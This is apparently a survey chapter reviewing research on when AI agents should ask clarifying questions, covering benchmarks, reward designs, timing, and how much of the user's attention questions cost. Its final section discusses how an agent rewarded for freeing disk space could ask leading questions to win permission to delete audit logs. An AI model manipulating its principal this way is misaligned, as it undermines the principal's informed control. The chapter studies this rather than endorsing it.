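An agent doing a job also has to judge whether it knows enough to do it, and it can neglect that judgement when the next step seems obvious. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the two tasks between two agents. One edits the code, and the other reads the record of the work so far and looks for missing information. They tested the pair on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, after removing details from the descriptions. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, including two comparison figures from an article about the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026).

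| Setup | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions possible | 54.8% |
| Details missing, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Details missing, worker and detector | 69.4% |
| Complete description | 70.4% |

The pair also asked no questions when it didn't need to. It asked nothing on 31% of the problems and solved 76.9% of those, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by an agent that couldn't ask. On the other problems, it asked about three questions each and solved 66%, compared with about 44% for the agent that couldn't ask (calculated from the overall figures).

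The pair also asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages of the job, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had already done much of the work.

This is a large improvement for a method that needs no training, but the detector's selectivity depends on the underlying model. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair again solved 69.4%, but it asked on 87% of the problems and averaged 8.7 questions. The pair also uses more computation than a single agent, which may account for some of its advantage.

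*CONTRA* (2026) reports that Edwards and Schuster's method, like plain prompting, often fails to ask necessary questions. CONTRA collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With at most five questions per task, it was better than either method at finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones, whichever of four models ran the agent. These scores measure the questions, not how much the finished programs improved.

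### Rewarding each question

Instructions and detectors make better use of what a model can already do, while training can change the model itself. In STaR-GATE, an early example by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), a model practised conversations with simulated users, and the researchers trained it on those that made an ideal final response most likely. This method rewards whole conversations, so a useless question gets the same credit as a useful one in the same conversation.

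Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present CIGAsk, a method that gives each question its own score. In one example, a user looking at a company's accounts asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", a tax figure. The table lists one amount for 2018 and another for 2019. The user wants the 2019 amount, which is 73,260.

During training, the model attempts each request five times and can ask up to three questions per attempt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, plays the user and knows which year is the right one. After each reply, a frozen copy of the model, which training never changes, estimates the probability of the right answer twice: once with the reply and once with the reply deleted. The difference between the logarithms is the question's information gain,

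$$\text{IG} = \ln P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{question and reply}) - \ln P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{question alone})$$

Unlike the information gain described earlier, this one uses only the reply the simulated user actually gave and checks it against the known right answer. Li, Wu and Meng limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3.

Suppose the frozen copy gives 73,260 a 20% chance without the reply and 60% once the user has said "2019". The gain is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10, which adds 0.33 to the reward. If the model had asked "Could you provide more context?" and the user had only repeated the request, the probability would have stayed at 20% and the question would have added nothing to the reward.

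The model earns up to 1 point for its final answer, depending on how closely it matches the right one. The last part of the reward depends on whether the model asks at all. The training data labels every request as ambiguous or clear. On an ambiguous request, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear one, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking.

| Request | What the model does | Final answer | Information gain | Asking bonus | Total |
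|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks which year, then answers correctly | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.30 | 1.63 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses the year correctly | 1.00 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous | Asks a vague question, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses the year wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | Answers correctly | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Clear | Asks a needless question, then answers correctly | 1.00 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

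The training algorithm compares the five attempts at a request and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned an above-average reward. It rescales the information gain and the other rewards separately before combining them, so the totals show which behaviour training favours but not exactly how strongly.

The bonus sets a threshold for when to ask. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a request being ambiguous, asking gives an average bonus of $0.3p - 0.3(1-p)$ and not asking gives $-0.3p$. Leaving the rest of the reward aside, asking is therefore better when $p$ is above one third. Like Ask-F1, this threshold does not depend on how much a wrong guess would harm the user.

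Li, Wu and Meng trained versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. The table compares methods using the version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), tested on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables and text.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
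| Instructions that leave the choice to the model | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitating example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the asking bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

A model trained to imitate about 1,300 conversations containing clarifying questions learned to answer better but never asked anything. Rewarding only the final answer did little to make it ask. Adding a bonus to the reward taught it to ask questions, and also rewarding information gain made those questions more useful.

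The model still asked too often. Only 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 such requests, it would ask a question on 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. It asked less often, about 6% and 9% of the time, on two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not seen in training.

The frozen copy also mattered. When the model in training scored its own questions instead, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. These figures come from one training run per method, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The method also requires training data with the ambiguous requests already marked.

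### Training for longer jobs

Answering a question about a table takes one step, but an agent that changes orders or repairs software can discover halfway through that it is missing information. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to work alongside a customer-service agent. After each tool call, this clarifier decides whether to ask the user a question. Its reward is how much the exchange raises the likelihood of a written statement of the user's true goal. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that only adds confusion earns a negative reward.

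The researchers trained the clarifier on 500 recorded conversations about shop orders from τ-Bench, a test with simulated customers. They tried it with five different agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. On average, the agents succeeded at 23.6% of the tasks with no clarifier, 23.0% with an untrained clarifier more than four times as large, and 27.3% with the trained one. The trained clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and made tasks only 0.3 steps longer.

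All five agents improved slightly. The average gain of 5.4 points on the airline tasks amounts to fewer than three tasks per agent. One agent succeeded at only 18% of tasks even when it had the user's full instructions from the start, so better questions could not have helped it much. With the trained clarifier, it reached 17.8%.

The choice of reward made a clear difference. When the reward was instead based on another language model's rating of the questions, the same agent did as well on shop tasks as it did with no clarifier, but fell from 14.3% to 8.0% on airline tasks. Questions can be rated highly without helping to complete the task.

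Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) started by observing that some missing details matter more than others and that users can't supply all of them. In their tests on software problems, a missing error message was the omission most closely associated with failure. Users could usually answer questions about things they could see or do, such as "Which Python version?", but not questions about a program's internal workings.

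They turned this into a reward with four equal parts. A set of questions scores well if the request doesn't already answer them, they are specific to the problem, the user could answer them, and they ask for the kinds of information that matter most. The parts apply in order, and a set that fails an early one gets no credit for the later ones. Without that rule, a model could score well by asking for facts the user had already given, since those are always answerable. Rewarding success on the whole job would have been more direct, but scoring each set of questions would have meant running a coding agent for up to 30 steps.

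The resulting model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on problems from other software projects, then tested it on 250 SWE-bench Verified problems with details removed. CLARITI asked all its questions before a separate coding agent started work.

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
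| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three problems out of 250, so it's fair to say that it matched GPT-5 with about 40% fewer questions. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might also need fewer questions. Only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable, so a real user would often have had to say "I don't know". CLARITI also asks all its questions at the start, so it can't help with obstacles that appear later.

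Scale Labs trained an agent to ask during the work. The researchers wanted to improve its Ask-F1, but that score arrives only at the end of a task and doesn't show which questions helped. They replaced it with 0.3 points for each question that finds a new blocker, minus 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus the share of blockers found by the end. In a task with four blockers, finding one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. Asking pays if

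$$0.55p - 0.1(1-p) > 0$$

where $p$ is the chance that the question finds a blocker. That is true whenever $p$ is above about 15%, so the reward encourages an agent to ask even when five questions in six will miss.

They trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 database tasks and, in a separate run, on 120 programming tasks. After each run, the model found more blockers on 30 new tasks of the same kind, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on either kind of task also improved its Ask-F1 on the other kind, though by less. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting doubts it can't resolve.

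The transfer to programming is encouraging, because a model that had only memorised which database terms tend to be vague would not have improved there. But all of these tasks leave out information, so the model may have carried over only a habit of asking several narrow questions per task.

### Do the lessons carry over to people?

Nearly all of this training relies on simulated users, because a model needs thousands of practice conversations and few people would sit through them. The simulated user is normally given the complete request and answers truthfully, however many questions it gets. A model may therefore learn to ask questions that work on simulated users but not on real people.

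Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier with a strict simulated user that gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If the simulated user had revealed the goal in reply to generic questions, the clarifier could have earned its reward without learning to ask good ones. But this strictness also trains the clarifier for users who withhold information, when a real person might answer "Could you tell me more?" with exactly the detail the agent needed.

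*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the training carries over. The assistant in the study writes descriptions for an image generator. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description. Its reward was the share of the missing details that appeared in its final description.

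The assistant was trained on 290 descriptions and tested on 78 others. With one question per missing detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the training had improved the questions rather than the guesses. When the assistant could choose when to stop asking, it usually stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

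The researchers then ran a study with 76 people, having published their plan in advance. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked. They did this six times, three with the untrained assistant and three with the trained one.

| Average per image | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
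| Gain in the description's similarity to the original | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in all questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

Although no real person took part in the training, it helped real users get closer matches in less time. Their gains in similarity were small, between 0.014 and 0.034 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the study didn't measure whether they were happier with the images. With simulated users, the trained assistant's advantage on the same kinds of measure was between 0.04 and 0.195. The real users wrote their own requests, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that results in simulation overstate how much people will benefit.

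A reward can shape questions in unintended ways. The training limited the number of questions but not their length, and the trained assistant's questions to people were about 21 words longer. The longer questions seem to have been worthwhile here, since people finished sooner, but they might not suit a principal reading on a phone.

The study also leaves out much of what makes asking hard. The participants could look at the photograph whenever they wanted, so they always knew the right answer, whereas a principal may never have thought about the audit logs. The assistant didn't have to decide whether to ask, because it kept asking until the person stopped it. The study also compared the trained model with the same small model before training, so a larger model with good instructions might have done as well.

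To settle the matter, researchers would have to let people bring their own tasks, some fully described and some not, and assign each task at random to one of two agents. Both agents would use the same model with the best available instructions, but only one would have trained with simulated users. Each agent would decide whether to ask questions. People would judge the results a few days later, after using them, and the researchers would record how long each person spent on questions and corrections. If the untrained agent got 60% of tasks right and the trained one 70%, the experiment would need about 360 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

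The researchers should also run both agents with a simulated user that wasn't used in training. If the trained agent does better with that simulated user but not with people, it has learned what simulated users reward. If people get better results from the trained agent without spending more time, including on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on, practice with simulated users teaches agents to ask well.

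## What questions return and what they cost

Suppose a finished job saves the principal an hour, and one question raises the agent's chance of doing it correctly from 50% to 60%. On average, the question is worth six minutes of the principal's time. The agent should ask if reading the question, answering it and getting back to other work takes the principal two minutes, and guess if it takes ten. Researchers have measured the benefit of asking many times, mostly with simulated users, but they have rarely measured how much of people's time the questions take.

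### How much answers improve the work

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had agents fix the same software problems, taken from SWE-bench Verified, under three conditions. The agents received the full problem description, a shortened one with nobody to ask, or the shortened one with a simulated user who knew the full description and which files needed changing. A language model wrote the shortened descriptions, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail.

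In the third condition, the instructions required agents to ask questions, because otherwise they hardly ever did. All six models then solved significantly more problems than they had from the short description alone. The relative gain was as high as 74%, which would take an agent from solving 20% of the problems to about 35%. The agents still solved fewer problems than they had with the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many.

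Some questions asked for things the agent could have found in the code, such as which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems where the user gave it file locations and 38% of the others. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the locations, 52% against 55%, and often searched the code again anyway. The models chose when to ask, so differences between the problems may explain part of these gaps. Still, the results suggest that an answer helps an agent less when it is good at finding the information itself.

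The overall gains are probably larger than most users would see. When the researchers compared their shortened descriptions with vague ones written by real users, the users' descriptions more often included error messages and code samples, which leave an agent with less to gain from asking.

### When a late answer still helps

An answer may be worth little once an agent has spent an hour building the wrong thing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers lose value, using 84 of the LHAW tasks. The missing detail in these tasks could concern the goal (what to deliver), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or the context.

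In this experiment, the researchers inserted a message containing the missing detail partway through the work. The agents could not ask for it themselves. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps that the same model needed with complete instructions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Missing detail | Known from the start | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
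|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many software tools | Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Many software tools | Input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Many software tools | Constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Many software tools | Context | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Programming | Goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
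| Programming | Input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Programming | Constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Programming | Context | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 75% |

In the tasks with many software tools, learning the goal early almost doubled the success rate, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The models guessed JSON, a format meant for programs, but the user wanted CSV, a simple table. When the message clarifying the format came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five steps. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

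Missing inputs mattered less at first, and the benefit faded more slowly. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look through the database, and some of what it learns is useful later. The constraint results for these tasks are uninformative because the agents rarely succeeded even when they knew the constraint from the start. The context results come from only five cases in the tool tasks and twelve in programming.

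Late answers still helped agents in Gulati and colleagues' programming tasks, which contradicts the researchers' summary that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through the task succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Late answers about inputs and constraints helped too. This is probably because an agent can rewrite code, and the tests check only the final version. Some of the answers counted as late weren't really late, though, because the shortest programming tasks took a single step and all five messages arrived at that step.

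Even in the tool tasks, most late answers did no harm and simply came too late to help. The drop from 33% to 25% for inputs amounts to two or three cases. (A third group, office tasks, showed little effect of timing, since agents succeeded at no more than 29% of them with complete instructions.)

A late answer is therefore still useful if the agent can easily redo the work that depends on it, so an agent that makes reversible changes gives the principal more time to reply. On the company server, an answer about the audit logs is useless once the agent has erased them, but almost as useful as it was at the start if the agent has only moved them to a holding folder.

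If the gains in the timing results applied to a single attempt, and success saved the principal an hour, learning the goal of a tool task 10% of the way through would be worth about 23 minutes. Learning it 50% of the way through would be worth about two and a half minutes, and a badly timed interruption could easily take that long.

This makes early questions attractive, but HIL-BENCH showed that agents discover many gaps only by starting work. A sensible compromise is to read first, then ask before changing anything. Early reading seems to waste little effort. In the office tasks, none of the steps agents took before a message 10% of the way through were unnecessary by the researchers' measure, compared with 22% of the steps before a message 90% of the way through.

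Without such prompting from the researchers, the models asked late or not at all. In 300 further office sessions, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions and warned them that details might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models notice more missing details, but nobody has repeated this timing measurement with them.

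### When asking makes replies worse

The missing details in these tasks had right answers. When an agent asks about taste, it can also go wrong by adapting its reply badly to the person's answer. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on problems in mathematics, science, medicine and social reasoning, using simulated users with different preferences, such as plain language and reassurance, or precise terms.

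Each model answered under three conditions: without knowing the user's preferences, after asking up to five questions, and with a full list of the preferences. A language model then graded how well each reply suited the user. The researchers set the score of the reply written without the preferences to 0 and that of the reply written with the full list to 100. Across ten sets of problems, asking questions led to a score below 0 in 61 of 210 combinations of model and problem set, or 29%. In those cases the reply suited the user less well than if the model had not asked, though sometimes only slightly. The highest score was 40, so even the best combination achieved less than half of the improvement that came with the full list.

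The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to give replies that suited their users better. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, extra questions improved replies to social problems and worsened replies to mathematics and science problems.

The replies also became less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of the problems with no preferences to consider, 61.8% when given the full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two thirds of the loss appeared even when the models had nothing to ask. They seem to have had trouble solving a problem and adapting the explanation at the same time. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Later systems designed for the purpose do better, such as the one Bose and colleagues built to learn which preferences go together.

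### What real people leave out

People often leave out information that simulated users would usually give. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a test called Ask2Decide, where an agent makes plans such as delivery routes and staff rosters. The other party, called the operator, knows facts missing from the agent's records.

What makes the test unusual is that a program calculates how much each fact matters. Suppose an agent is planning rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same either way. For each fact, the program finds the plan that would do least badly whether or not the fact is true, and takes that plan's worst loss as the value of knowing. (The value of information uses the average instead of the worst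 case.)

The value of an answer depends on what the agent already knows. On a scale where 1 is a plan nobody can carry out, knowing vehicle 1's deadline is worth 0.353 to an agent with only the records, but 0.007 to an agent that knows all the other missing facts. Knowing that no ride may last longer than 25 minutes is worth nothing by itself but 0.141 once the agent knows the rest, so an agent that valued each question separately would never ask about that rule.

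Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks. Their replies averaged 24 characters, not counting spaces and punctuation, while those of a language model given the same role averaged 35. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the model's.

With human operators, 33% of the agent's first plans were impossible to carry out. After up to two revisions, this fell to 8%, about the same as with the simulated user. So terse people could still steer the agent to a workable plan, which supports the view that agents can act first and accept correction. But the software could check each plan for the participants, an advantage most principals lack. Without that check, a dispatcher might not discover a mistake until a van came back late.

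The 43% also depends partly on the rules of the experiment. Tang and colleagues told participants to answer only questions about a specific object, so that an agent couldn't collect every fact by asking "Any other constraints?" Participants may have applied the same restraint when they rejected a plan. In ordinary work, a principal might answer that open question helpfully, which would make it one of the best to ask.

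The researchers used the sessions to build a simulated operator that replies more like a person, and tested four newer models with it on 43 tasks. When the models had to ask for the facts, 58–98% of their first plans were impossible, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. One model asked almost nothing. The other three learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar facts that did not change it.

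In the larger tasks, even that small preference for useful facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of those that didn't. Rejections from the operator rescued most plans in the easier tasks but few in the larger ones, where most final plans still failed. An agent can therefore take up the principal's time with many reasonable-sounding questions and learn very little that helps.

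### Putting a price on attention

Counting questions treats a useful one and a pointless one as equal burdens. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to price them separately. A language model rates how easy each question is to read, $r$, from 0 to 20. It also rates how valuable the answer is likely to be, $v$, from 0 to 10, before seeing the reply. A question scores low on value if the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. The cost in units of attention is

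$$1 + \left(1 - \frac{r}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v}{10}\right)$$

A clear, necessary question with $r = 18$ and $v = 9$ costs 1.2 units, while a confusing request for something the user has already said, with $r = 8$ and $v = 1$, costs 2.5 units.

To check this measure, two annotators read 120 pairs of conversations. When both conversations in a pair had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher calculated cost more tiring 75% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted the more tiring conversation 57% of the time, little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do. But the annotators read transcripts of simulated conversations, and being interrupted may feel different from reading about it.

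Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to one, two or three questions per task. The tasks were in customer service and shopping, with simulated users. Agents with no limit asked 2.8 questions on average and scored about 49 points out of 100. About 14 of those points came from asking. The next table shows how much each increase in the limit added to the score, calculated from the published results.

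| Change in the limit | Points gained | Share of the total attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| From no questions to one | 6.8 | 27% |
| From one to two | 3.1 | 21% |
| From two to three | 1.2 | 16% |
| From three to no limit | 2.8 | 36% |

The first question produced about half of the benefit and took about a quarter of the attention. Beyond three questions, each unit of attention added less than two points. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention is therefore better off with a limit of three questions, while a more patient user is better off letting the agent ask freely.

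Models varied widely around the average. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than 7 points per unit of attention, while the other six gained at most 3.3. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. For a user who values a unit of attention at three points, the three most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one.

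Agents reduced the attention they needed from users by another 13%, with little loss in score, by checking each question against a record of what the user had already said. But in the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit uncovered only 31% of the requirements that the simulated shoppers had in mind, so asking too much was not always the main problem.

This is the most complete attempt so far to measure benefit and burden together, but it doesn't establish how much benefit would justify a given burden. Nobody has asked real users how many points they would give up to save a unit of attention, or how many minutes a unit represents. The researchers also decided to weight reading effort and pointlessness equally before they had any human judgements.

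### What questions do to the people who answer them

Few studies directly measure the burden that questions place on the people who answer them. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant to make everyday choices, such as picking a smart lock or planning a group dinner. For half the participants, the assistant asked two multiple-choice questions before each recommendation. Each person received one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement.

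| Average result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change to suit their own taste | 19% | 11% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People liked the questions. Only 17% agreed that answering them was extra effort, and those who answered felt the assistant understood them better. The drop in requests for changes that were a matter of taste suggests that the assistant had learned useful preferences from the answers.

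The questions also made people less careful. For example, someone might say they wanted to install the lock themselves within a week, and the assistant would recommend one they could install themselves but that took two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of recommendations when the mistake was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was in a part they had not been asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people feel something is settled once they have discussed it. People may also have looked less closely at a paragraph that visibly followed their own choice.

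This side effect can be large enough to cancel the benefit of asking. If people accept 39% of flawed recommendations without questions and 52% with them, the questions have to prevent a quarter of the flaws to keep the number accepted the same. The experiment can't show whether questions would do that, because the researchers wrote the recommendations in advance and fixed the number of flaws. In real use, questions should prevent some mistakes about the person's preferences, but not mistakes where the assistant ignores a requirement it already has.

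The participants who answered questions spent about 46 seconds less reading and evaluating each recommendation, partly because they checked less. The researchers left the time spent answering out of these measures, so it is unknown whether the two questions took less time to answer than they saved.

The few experiments described earlier that measured people's time or workload also gave encouraging results, but the participants had all sat down to answer questions rather than being interrupted while busy with something else.

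### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table shows the most common reasons, as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
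|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
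| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most tests of clarifying questions remove a detail from a request and check whether the agent asks for it. These tests resemble the 13% of stops caused by vague requests more than the 35% in which the agent offered a choice of approaches. Such a choice may have no right answer, and the person may not have thought about it before. So most of the evidence that questions improve results comes from a kind of question that is fairly uncommon in practice, at least in this product.

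In almost a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrected a mistake, which also suggests that the agent failed to ask some questions it should have asked. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may be asking unnecessary questions. Features such as its planning mode may also affect how often it asks. The records show how often the agent asked questions, but not whether the answers were worth the trouble.

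Experienced Claude Code users seem to prefer to step in when something looks wrong rather than approve everything in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). This pattern fits the case for acting first, although it concerns permission to act more than questions about what the user wants.

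Half of all turns lasted 45 seconds or less, so many users were probably still at the screen when a question arrived and may have needed only a few seconds to answer. The longest turns lasted over 45 minutes, and by then the user had probably moved on to something else. The same question then takes more effort to answer, and the answer may come too late to be much use.

Supervising an agent takes effort even when it asks nothing. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervision mentally demanding. Supervision included reviewing code, monitoring progress, approving actions and deciding when to step in, so the survey doesn't show how much of the strain comes from questions. Fewer questions might even increase the strain if developers then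 had to watch more closely for wrong guesses.

The survey also shows that approval can be unreliable. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Someone who checks every line of code may still, without much thought, approve the command that deletes the audit logs. The volunteers came from social media, personal referrals and a paid research platform, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

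### When asking pays

The evidence for asking is strongest when the agent lacks a fact that it can't find or guess, the user knows that fact, and the answer arrives before the agent has done much that depends on it. The improvement is then large enough to justify several minutes of the user's time. The evidence is weaker for questions about taste, where an agent that uses the answers poorly can produce a reply worse than a generic one. It is weaker still for a fourth or fifth question, unless the agent is unusually good at choosing what to ask.

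No one has yet measured the whole exchange with people doing their own work. Such a measurement would have to include the time people spend reading and answering questions, returning to whatever the questions interrupted, and checking and correcting the result. It would also count mistakes that people accepted because being asked questions had reassured them.

The developer of a widely used agent could do this without a laboratory. Whenever the agent was about to ask about something easy to undo, the software could randomly choose whether to send the question or have the agent state its best guess and continue. Users would have to agree to this beforehand. Suppose 20% of the guesses were wrong and each wrong guess took ten minutes to fix. Guessing would then lose an average of two minutes, and a question would be worth sending only if it took up less of the principal's time than that. The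 developer could also use the same records to see how the answer differs between a user who is watching the screen and one who left half an hour ago.

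## When an agent's questions become manipulation

On the company server, the agent could ask a neutral question, "Should I delete the audit logs or keep them?", or a leading one, "You don't need those old audit logs any more, do you?" Suppose half of all principals want the logs deleted. When asked the neutral question, 95% of principals give the answer that matches what they want. When asked the leading question, 95% of those who want the logs deleted agree that they don't need them, but so do 40% of those who don't want them deleted.

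| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of principals who say yes | 50% | 67.5% |
| Chance that a yes matches what the principal wants | 95% | 70% |
| Information gain | 0.71 bits | 0.28 bits |

An agent learns less from the answer to a leading question, so it should avoid asking one when it is trying to find out what a person wants. But if its developers reward it for freeing disk space, it has an incentive to ask leading questions, because they get it more permission to delete files.

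One can distinguish steering a principal from learning what they want by checking whether the principal can see the influence, whose aim it serves, and whether the principal would accept it after hearing an explanation. If the agent mentions that the auditors need the logs until March, the principal's answer may change, but the principal can see and judge the reason and would probably be glad to have heard it.

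### Two definitions

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes, which are incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective, which rules out accidental influence. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It does the most to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which a person knows about and agrees to, and from coercion, which a person knows about but doesn't agree to.

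*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. On this definition, manipulation is harmful as a process, even when it fails or leads to no bad outcome. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to, so a leading question about log files would rarely qualify.

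The table applies both definitions to three things an agent might do.

| What the agent does | Carroll and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a leading question | Manipulation if the agent gains from one answer, plans for it, and the principal doesn't notice the push | Manipulation if the wording deliberately exploits a bias, even if the principal answers no |
| Preselects an option and labels it "recommended" | Unclear: the label is visible, but its effect on the principal may not be | Usually a nudge, which they treat separately, unless the recommendation misrepresents something |
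| Asks for personal data that the task doesn't need | Covert if the principal doesn't know the purpose | Deception if the agent gives a false reason; otherwise a poor fit |

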